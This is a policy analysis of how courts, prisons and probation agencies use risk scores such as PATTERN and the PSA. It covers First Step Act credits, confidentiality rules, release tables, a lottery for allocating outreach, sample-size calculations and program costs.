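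Under eCFR's *First Step Act Time Credits* (2022), as it stood in August 2026, people of any risk level can earn "time credits" unless they are serving a sentence for an excluded offense, such as many violent and sex offenses. The regulation doesn't let everyone who earns credits use them.

| Risk rating | Credit for each 30 days | Whether the person can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum or low at the last two assessments | 15 days | Yes |
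| Medium or high | 10 days | Only if the rating falls or the warden approves a petition |

A prisoner can use the credits once they equal the time left on the sentence. The first 365 days go toward starting supervised release (supervision after prison) earlier, and the rest go toward home confinement or a halfway house. Over 36 periods of 30 days, or about three years, a low-risk prisoner on the higher rate earns 540 days of credit and can leave prison that much sooner. A high-risk prisoner earns 360 days but may never use them.

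To approve a petition, a warden must find that the person isn't a danger, is unlikely to reoffend, and has made a good-faith effort to lower their risk. Between February 2023 and February 2025, the Bureau approved 36 of 304 petitions, all from people at medium risk. About 25,000 people at medium or high risk were eligible to earn credits at the end of 2024, so hardly any had applied.

The rules have since changed, but the change doesn't help this group. From September 30, 2026, prisoners start earning credits when their sentence begins, even if they are still waiting for transfer to their assigned prison, according to IANS (2026). The Bureau couldn't drop the risk test by regulation because the test is written into the law. The Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, relied on that fact when it rejected a claim by a prisoner rated medium risk.

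Under the risk principle, high-risk people should come first for rehabilitation. The Act puts them on the same program lists as everyone else but gives them less reason to join. Congress may have meant the rule as an incentive, since people who complete certain programs can lower their scores and then use their credits. But the programs are hard to get into. GAO reviewed 16 prisoners' files and found that 10 had been on a waiting list for more than two years, though some programs admit people only near the end of a sentence. Of about 140,000 prisoners, 23 percent completed no program or activity from 2022 through 2024.

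Ratings can also get worse. In a case published by FindLaw (2026), the Bureau raised a prisoner named Benson from low to medium risk after his arrival. He had 220 days of credit when he filed his petition, but with a medium rating he could use them only if the rating fell or a warden agreed.

Errors in the score can keep people in prison longer. The Justice Department's own review found that PATTERN overestimates new arrests and returns to prison for Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people, and that the overestimate for Black prisoners had grown.

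GAO also found that people can earn credits without taking part in programs. Anyone who is eligible, has completed the required questionnaires and hasn't declined a recommended program keeps earning them, so a low-risk person can leave early without attending a class. In practice the score determines who can leave early, but access to help depends heavily on waiting lists.

Many low-risk prisoners don't get the full benefit either. Of 29,934 people who could have moved to home confinement or a halfway house in the last nine months of 2024, 71 percent didn't get all the time they had earned. Staff mostly blamed a lack of halfway-house beds. In February, GAO's *Bureau of Prisons* (2026) reported that the Bureau didn't know how many people still in prison could already have moved. The Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) created an office in September to manage the credits and programs.

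### Blame for the wrong decision

Suppose ten defendants each have a 20 percent chance of a new arrest. If a judge releases all ten, police will probably arrest about two of them, and reporters can find out who released them. If the judge jails all ten, about eight of them would not have been arrested again, but nobody can tell which eight. A judge who wants to avoid criticism will therefore detain more people than the risk justifies. Many people also assume that defendants who miss court do so on purpose, which adds to the pressure to detain.

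The evidence that judges act out of fear of blame comes mostly from interviews. Program staff in Queens thought judges ordered stricter supervision to protect themselves, and some Virginia judges said a low score made a lenient sentence easier to defend. These accounts are believable, but they don't show how many decisions this fear changes.

Fear of blame also explains only some of the cases. It could lead a judge to order a service, because releasing someone with counseling and weekly check-ins seems less risky than releasing them with nothing. That fits New York, where many people got supervision instead of release without conditions. But it can't explain why a court wouldn't text reminders to defendants it has already released, because nobody would blame a judge for a reminder.

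Needless jailing can also draw blame when someone can prove the mistake. The San Francisco court publicly called it "unacceptable" to jail people in good standing because of faulty reports. Those reports could be checked against what the defendants had done, but no one can check a prediction about what a jailed person would have done if released.

Wardens have a similar problem under the First Step Act. To approve a petition from someone the Bureau rates as medium or high risk, they have to certify that the person is unlikely to reoffend. Prison staff told GAO that petitions fail because people don't meet the legal criteria. Wardens may also be reluctant to put their names to such a judgment, but the approval figures don't show whether they are.

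### Forecasts are easier than trials

An agency can build a risk score from records it already has, but it usually needs a trial to learn what effect a service has. The First Step Act requires both kinds of research. The Justice Department has checked PATTERN's accuracy every year, but by September 2025 the Bureau had finished evaluating only 2 of its 48 programs for reducing reoffending and was evaluating 17 more.

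One of the finished evaluations covers an anger management course. Among people who later returned to prison, those who had completed the course returned after about 20 months, compared with 17 months for those who hadn't. That comparison leaves out everyone who stayed out of prison, so it can't show whether the course kept anybody from returning.

Liu and colleagues make the same complaint about such systems in general. Agencies test how well the systems predict, but are rarely held to account for whether anyone is better off. Better evidence may not be enough, however. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the job program estimated to help each client most, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

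The shortage of trials is a good explanation for why agencies don't target services by benefit, but it doesn't explain well why courts use scores for control and not for help, because courts don't demand trials before they impose control. In 2019, more counties used electronic monitoring than sent court reminders, even though the case for monitoring was weak. Most of the large reminder trials came later, but text messages cost so little that courts hardly needed to wait for the results.

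### The case for no scores at all

Some reformers think courts shouldn't use these scores even to help people. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce pretrial jailing, had encouraged courts to adopt risk tools, expecting them to show judges that most released people do well. It changed its mind in February 2020, writing in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* that the tools rest on data shaped by racism in policing and the courts, and that using the data deepens the inequality. Some places that adopted the tools had released many more people and many had not, but racial disparities persisted in both.

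The institute had always opposed using scores to decide on detention, and now also opposed using them to set check-ins, curfews, drug tests or electronic monitoring, which would rule out tables like Cook County's. It wanted community organizations to help people with needs such as treatment and transportation, without forecasting their risk. A later paper, the Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessments*, added that the tools don't accurately predict how people will behave after release.

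This opposition does little to explain why courts rarely use scores to allocate help. Many courts already used a pretrial tool by then, and few seem to have used it mainly to allocate services. The institute was reacting to how courts used scores.

Its doubts about the tools' record are reasonable. A brief from the previous December, *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), also found it unclear whether the tools typically cause large and lasting falls in jailing. New Jersey, the usual counterexample, introduced the PSA statewide in 2017, and its pretrial jail population fell sharply. But the state also cut back cash bail, and Liu and colleagues warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of the reforms that come with them.

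The objection about biased data is weaker when a score leads only to an offer of help. If heavy policing inflates a Black defendant's score, he moves up the list for a counselor's call. The Johnson County model erred in the other direction, missing more of the Black people who would return to jail. The institute's supporters can argue more convincingly that scores spread from one use to another, as when Wisconsin judges used treatment scores in sentencing. A list of people to help is also a list of people staff expect to be arrested, and a prosecutor or police department may ask for it.

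The undated *Risk Assessment Policy Statement* takes a middle position. It would let judges use the tools only to find people they can release within hours and people who need services. It argues that "risk assessment" is really needs assessment because the tools predict how someone will do without help. That isn't quite right, because developers usually fit the tools to records that include people who got help. Judges also can't tell from a score whether someone needs a ride or a doctor.

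Courts that want to help people can often do so without a score. They can text everyone, and a jail can ask people about their health and housing, as Johnson County's does with its eight mental health questions. But if a treatment program has 50 places and 200 people qualify, someone has to choose. A court without a score might use a waiting list or a caseworker's impression of who would make good use of the place. Liu and colleagues cite research on housing vouchers, where agencies without a predictive model use priority categories that reflect a loose mix of values, including old ideas about which poor people deserve help.

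## What courts and probation agencies would have to change

Courts and probation agencies could use scores to offer help without inventing many new rules. Some of the rules they would need are already law somewhere, and others appear in two sets of voluntary national standards. The *Pretrial Standards* (2024) of the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA) cover the period between arrest and the end of the case. *Advancing Fairness and Transparency* (Desmarais, D'Amora and Tavárez, 2022) gives guidelines, funded by the Justice Department, for using risk and needs scores after conviction and sentencing. Neither covers the sentencing decision itself, so a judge choosing between probation and prison has to look elsewhere, for instance to rulings like *Loomis* in Wisconsin.

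### Who may see a score or an interview

A defendant has little reason to tell a caseworker about his drug habit if the prosecutor can use the answer. In federal cases, the U.S. Code allows officers to use what they learn in pretrial work only for the bail decision, and otherwise requires them to keep it confidential. The lawyers on both sides get the officer's report, and federal regulations add exceptions, including one for research. Regulations from the U.S. Courts explain that if prosecutors could use the answers, people would stop cooperating and judges would lose information they need.

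Protections for a defendant's interview answers vary by jurisdiction. Rhode Island's statute, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Confidentiality of pretrial services program records*, prevents anyone from getting the answers without the defendant's written consent, even by subpoena, with exceptions such as information the court needs to set release conditions. According to NAPSA, Minnesota bars the use of the answers, and any evidence that grew out of them, against the defendant at trial. The District of Columbia bars prosecutors from using the answers to prove guilt, but its courts have let them use an answer to contradict a defendant who testifies differently.

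The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies wants staff to tell people before an interview that they can decline it or skip questions, and that declining won't rule out release. Staff shouldn't ask about the current charge. Nobody should use the file to decide guilt, and a rule, preferably a statute, should bar anyone who receives information from it from passing it on for another purpose.

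The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA) would let the judge and prosecutor see a defendant's pretrial file at sentencing, and let police see it when they reasonably suspect the person of a new crime. If a man admits to daily drug use in March because he wants a treatment place, the prosecutor could bring it up at his sentencing in June. An agency that wants people to ask for help should withhold answers about health in both situations, though police with a warrant could still get the person's address.

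Scores need a separate rule because a promise to protect interview answers doesn't cover the court records that supply much of a score. Desmarais and colleagues recommend a written policy on whom staff will assess, when, and how the results will affect decisions and services. They also say a score shouldn't justify more intervention than the offense does. A county could add a list of people who may never see the outreach score, starting with judges, prosecutors and police. This would be simpler than Wisconsin's approach of giving judges the score with warnings about how to read it.

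Keeping scores secret could make lenient sentences harder to defend, since some Virginia judges said that a low score helped them justify one. A county could reduce this problem by following NAPSA's rule that people and their lawyers can see their files on request, with exceptions such as protecting someone who gave information in confidence. A defense lawyer could then decide whether to bring up the score.

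### Release tables that lead to an offer

Some courts already leave detention out of the tables that turn scores into release conditions. In its guidance on one such table, for a pretrial tool developed in Ohio, California Courts (2024) leaves out detention because state law and local court rules determine who is eligible for it.

The change can make a large difference to an individual defendant. Under the 2015 framework for Arizona, the 22-year-old arrested for shoplifting, with a 4 for missing court and a 5 for new arrest, fell into the strictest category. The Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from a small California county, places him at the second of three release levels with the same scores. The table labels his row "73% Likely to Appear" and his column "55% Likely Arrest Free". Even people with the highest scores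 are 65 percent likely to come to court, according to the table, and a judge who reads the scores as chances of success may find release easier to accept.

Removing detention as an option doesn't by itself provide services, however. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research says a table should match scores to "services and supports", but a court can't order everyone with a high score into treatment. NAPSA prohibits release conditions aimed at rehabilitation, as well as "blanket" conditions, such as drug tests for everyone with a drug charge. For people with higher scores, the table should therefore recommend offering services, not requiring them. A simple version might use only the PSA's score for missing court.

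| Score | What staff do | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Text before each hearing | Come to court |
| 3 or 4 | Also phone anyone who doesn't reply, and offer a ride | Come to court |
| 5 or 6 | Also assign one caseworker, who offers help with housing, treatment or work | Come to court, and meet any condition the judge justifies for that person |

Caseworkers would have to ask people what they need. In its training material, NAPSA promotes the pretrial interview partly because it gives people a chance to ask for help. NAPSA also lists having no services to offer as one of the excuses agencies give for skipping the interview.

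A table has little effect if staff and judges often depart from it. NAPSA would limit staff departures from the assessment to 5 to 15 percent of recommendations, split about evenly between more and less supervision. Each departure could move a person only one level and would need a supervisor's approval. These limits don't apply to judges, who in Queens often ordered strict supervision for people recommended for release without conditions. A court could still publish how often its judges depart from the table and in which direction.

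### When someone refuses help

The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA) lets agencies refer anyone under supervision to treatment or social services. It would make a service a condition of release only for people with both high risk and high needs, and only if a clinical assessment shows that the need makes a missed hearing or new arrest more likely. The service must also be free to the person. NAPSA argues that most people's needs don't raise their pretrial risk, that treatment often lasts longer than the case, and that no research links ordered treatment to better pretrial results.

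The law on ordering treatment before trial is unsettled. In 2007 a Washington appeals court struck down release conditions that required a drug assessment and Alcoholics Anonymous meetings. A federal court in New York had accepted similar conditions in 2001, as long as their purpose was to help the person succeed before trial and not to punish.

Agencies that offer voluntary services also have to decide what staff tell the judge. MDRC's *Shifting the Paradigm in Pretrial Justice* raises the question of whether agencies should report people who don't take part. NAPSA protects a defendant who declines the interview but has no rule for one who accepts release and then turns down a counselor, so an agency would have to write its own. The safest rule is that staff never tell the court whether someone accepted, refused or dropped out.

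Even that rule wouldn't stop judges from guessing. Defense lawyers will want to mention good attendance, and a judge who often hears about it may assume the worst when a lawyer says nothing. Staff could reduce the problem by refusing to write attendance letters, but then clients who had worked hard at treatment couldn't have that work count in their favor.

Courts will still require some people to use services as a condition of release. NAPSA advises agencies not to recommend jail for anyone who has attended every hearing and has no new arrest, even if that person broke other conditions, for example by skipping counseling. NAPSA also wants agencies and courts to agree on which lapses staff can handle themselves, such as a first missed appointment, and which they must report. These rules would reduce the harm from net-widening, because people with unnecessary conditions would be less likely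 to go to jail for breaking them.

Probation is different because a judge has already imposed a sentence and can order treatment as part of it. Desmarais and colleagues tell agencies to increase both supervision and services as risk rises, while using the least restrictive level that will manage the risk. Philadelphia's trials are a reason to separate the two, since high-risk people there did better with therapy but worse with weekly visits. A probation department could assign each person separate levels for services and supervision, with a rule that a higher service level never adds supervision appointments.

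### Moving officers' time away from low-risk people

Desmarais and colleagues describe a short screening questionnaire that can save departments time by identifying, before supervision begins, people who clearly don't need a full assessment. Developers design these questionnaires to overestimate risk so that they miss few risky people. A department that used the questionnaire alone to set supervision would therefore supervise too many people, so everyone the questionnaire flags needs the longer assessment.

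Staff can also reduce supervision as people do well. Desmarais and colleagues recommend repeating assessments that include changeable needs, and considering less supervision when risk falls. NAPSA prefers phone or video contact and gives the example of someone who earns phone check-ins by coming to a set number of meetings. According to NAPSA's *The Standard*, St. Croix County, Wisconsin, tried giving fewer drug tests to defendants who followed the rules, and still had the policy years later.

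The largest saving is probably in caseloads. A department like Philadelphia's could free about four officer posts for every 1,000 low-risk people it moved to lighter supervision. It could turn some of those posts into jobs for counselors or caseworkers, whose work officers aren't trained to do, instead of using them to supervise high-risk people more closely. That may require a new budget line and the agreement of the officers' union.

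### Who should provide the help

Three kinds of local agency could plausibly run the services.

| Agency | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Probation department | Already has scores, offices and regular contact | Clients may fear that an officer will report what they say |
| Health department | Has clinical staff and strict privacy rules | Usually doesn't know court dates |
| Public defender | Knows court dates and has a duty to keep clients' secrets | Doesn't reach people with private lawyers |

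Privacy rules are a strong reason to have a health agency run drug treatment. Federal law generally bars federally funded treatment programs from revealing that someone has a drug problem without that person's written consent. NAPSA explains that the rule exists partly to protect patients from consequences in criminal cases. Under HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, staff who share health information for a permitted purpose should generally share only the minimum needed.

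Reminders and rides don't need that protection. A public defender's office can provide them using staff who already know the hearing dates, as the offices in Santa Clara and Hennepin counties do. The county would need a court office to text defendants the public defender doesn't represent.

Some counties have no local behavioral health provider. In Cass County, Indiana, the only one moved 45 minutes away. The county's pretrial program put interns in the courthouse to offer voluntary support, at no cost. NAPSA reports that arrests and technical violations related to drug use fell by 25 percent. In a small county, a drop that size can happen by chance, and NAPSA mentions no comparison group. The county still acted on the results and set up its own team of therapists, who bill Medicaid and private insurance.

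### Linking records and keeping them private

A county that wants to forecast who will return to jail may need to link records from several agencies. Johnson County removed names from its linked records before researchers saw them, but Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge that someone might still have identified people from the many remaining details. The researchers therefore worked on secure servers under data use agreements.

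Under NAPSA's standards, researchers who receive a pretrial agency's files should sign an agreement that states their purpose, names everyone who will see the records, and bars them from passing the records on or trying to identify anyone. The agreement may also require them to destroy the data after a set time. These terms work well for research, but an outreach program has to match the results to names every month, so the county would also need a rule about who holds the key that connects scores to people. One or two people in the county's technology department could keep the key and send the finished list only to the outreach team.

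The county should also leave some records out of the forecast. NAPSA warns against letting shared pretrial information grow into databases unrelated to the reason for sharing it, so the forecast shouldn't include interview answers from bail hearings. Drug treatment records generally need the patient's written consent. It is harder to decide whether to use jail questionnaires. Johnson County used them to find people with a history of mental health problems, but someone answering a jail nurse's questions is unlikely to expect a phone call about the answers a year later. Jail staff could tell people about this use before asking the questions.

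A ranking by recent bookings avoids most of these problems because it needs only the jail's own records.

### A program with 100 places a month

Suppose a county's mental health center can offer outreach to 100 people a month. Each month, the county jail releases 300 people who reported symptoms on its questionnaire or asked for help, and who haven't been in the program's draw in the past year. The county texts all 300 before their hearings and gives them the center's phone number. Staff refer anyone in immediate danger to care at once, outside the draw.

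Software ranks everyone else by risk, divides them into three equal bands, and draws names at random within each band. The table leaves out the emergency referrals for simplicity.

| Risk band | Eligible | Offered outreach | Not drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Middle | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Lowest | 100 | 20 | 80 |

As in Johnson County, caseworkers get a list of names without the risk bands, phone the people on it, and visit those they can't reach. Anyone can say no, and nobody tells the court. People who aren't drawn can still use the center, and each person's result stands for a year.

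The county could instead offer places in order of risk score, starting with the highest, and hold a lottery only among people tied at the last score, as Kentucky did with unemployed workers. Everyone at high risk would then get an offer, but the county would learn how well the services work only for people near the cutoff. The lottery across the whole list also covers people between the top scores and the middle, whom Johnson County's trial mostly missed. It still gives someone in the highest band two and a half times the chance of a place as someone in the lowest.

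The lottery would leave out some high-risk people by chance, but any rule would leave out 200 of the 300. The county could end the lottery once it knows which 100 benefit most.

NAPSA has no rule for choosing among people when there are too few places. Desmarais and colleagues give counties a way to check whether a draw like this one is fair. Every six months, a county would compare the average number and the types of services that people of each race, ethnicity and gender receive.

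### How many people it takes to learn who benefits

Suppose outreach cuts the share of high-risk people who return to jail within a year from 51 to 47 percent, about the drop estimated in Johnson County. The number of people a trial needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.51 × 0.49 + 0.47 × 0.53) ÷ (0.51 − 0.47)².

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent if outreach does nothing. The 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting the drop if it's real, at 80 percent. The middle part, 0.499, measures how much the results vary by chance. So n = 7.84 × 0.499 ÷ 0.0016, or about 2,450 people in each group.

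The example county adds 50 people a month to each group in its highest band. It would need 49 months to reach 2,450 people per group, and another year to see who went back to jail. A county that could offer only 10 places a month would need more than 20 years.

The number needed to detect a change depends mostly on the size of the change, and the same proportional change is easier to detect when the outcome is common.

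| Outcome | Without the service | With it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail booking, high-risk people | 51% | 47% | 2,450 |
| Jail booking, low-risk people, same proportional drop | 10% | 9.2% | 21,300 |
| Missed hearing, with a drop like that from New York's texts | 38% | 30% | 550 |
| Use of mental health services, with a rise like Johnson County's | 16% | 27% | 215 |

The county could enroll enough high-risk people in about four months to learn whether outreach gets them into care. It could set a rule in advance that if service use in a risk band hasn't risen after a year, that band's places go to the other bands. Getting people into care doesn't prove that fewer of them will go to jail, but outreach that doesn't get them into care is unlikely to keep them out of jail.

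Counties would have to pool their results to learn about jail bookings. Five counties of this size could enroll enough high-risk people in about 10 months if they all used the same eligibility rules and counted bookings the same way. They wouldn't need the same risk score, since each could divide its own list into three bands.

Comparing the effect of outreach across risk bands takes more people than measuring it in one. Suppose outreach prevents four bookings per 100 people in one band and none in another, and about half the people in each band would otherwise return to jail. Detecting that difference would take about 4,900 people in each of four groups, or nearly 20,000 in all. A state could reach that number over several years, but a single county almost certainly couldn't.

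Desmarais and colleagues think that about 500 people are probably enough to check whether a risk score predicts reoffending locally. They also ask agencies to repeat the check at least every five years, while the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA) recommends every two or three. An agency can meet these standards and still not know whether its services help anyone. Under the most relevant NAPSA rule, agencies should track how services relate to pretrial results, but they don't need a comparison group.

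### What it would cost and who would pay

NAPSA suggests calculating staffing from the time each task takes, rather than recommending a caseload size. Suppose phoning takes half an hour a person and a home visit takes two hours. If caseworkers call all 100 people and reach 45, as in Johnson County's phone program, they would spend 50 hours a month on calls and 110 on visits to the other 55. If each caseworker works about 130 hours a month, the county would need slightly more than one.

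Results for America's estimate for that phone program implies a cost of roughly $263 a case for treatment after the call. The assumed cost of the caseworkers in the table is $110,000 a year.

| Item | Yearly cost | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Texts for 3,600 people at 60 cents | $2,160 | Court |
| Caseworkers | $110,000 | County, from freed probation posts |
| Treatment for people among the 1,200 offered outreach | $315,600 | Medicaid, private insurance and the county |
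| Total | About $428,000 | |

Using Philadelphia's lighter supervision for 1,000 low-risk people would save officers' time, and about a third of that time could cover the caseworkers. Treatment is most of the cost, so the program depends on whether clients have insurance and whether the center can bill for their treatment, as Cass County's therapists do.

If outreach prevented four bookings per 100 people in the highest band and none elsewhere, the program would keep about 24 people a year out of jail, at a cost of nearly $18,000 each. Once the county knew this, it could offer outreach to everyone in the highest band and keep 48 people a year out, at about $9,000 each. Few counties would pay that much only to prevent bookings, so the argument for the program depends largely on the value of the treatment. The county may not save much on its jail either, because the sheriff still has to staff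 the building when a few beds are empty.

A state agency or the Justice Department would be the most sensible funder of a pooled trial, because every county could use the results. A single county has little reason to pay for research that its neighbors could use for free.

The county would also have to decide whether a forecasting model is worth its price. Liu and colleagues argue that agencies should count the full cost of building, buying and maintaining such systems, and that adding resources may sometimes do more good than choosing more carefully who gets them. If a model cost $100,000 a year, the same money would pay for 23 more places a month at about $356 each. In Johnson County's historical test, about 73 percent of the people picked by a simple ranking of recent bookings returned to jail, compared with 82 percent of those picked by the model. At those rates, the simple ranking with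 123 places would reach about 90 people who return to jail, while the model with 100 places would reach 82. The simple ranking would still reach more as long as over two thirds of the people it picked returned.

Sharing a model could cost each county much less than building its own. The software Johnson County's researchers used to build and test their forecasts is public, and a state could run one system for many counties. Each county would still have to check the forecasts against its own records.
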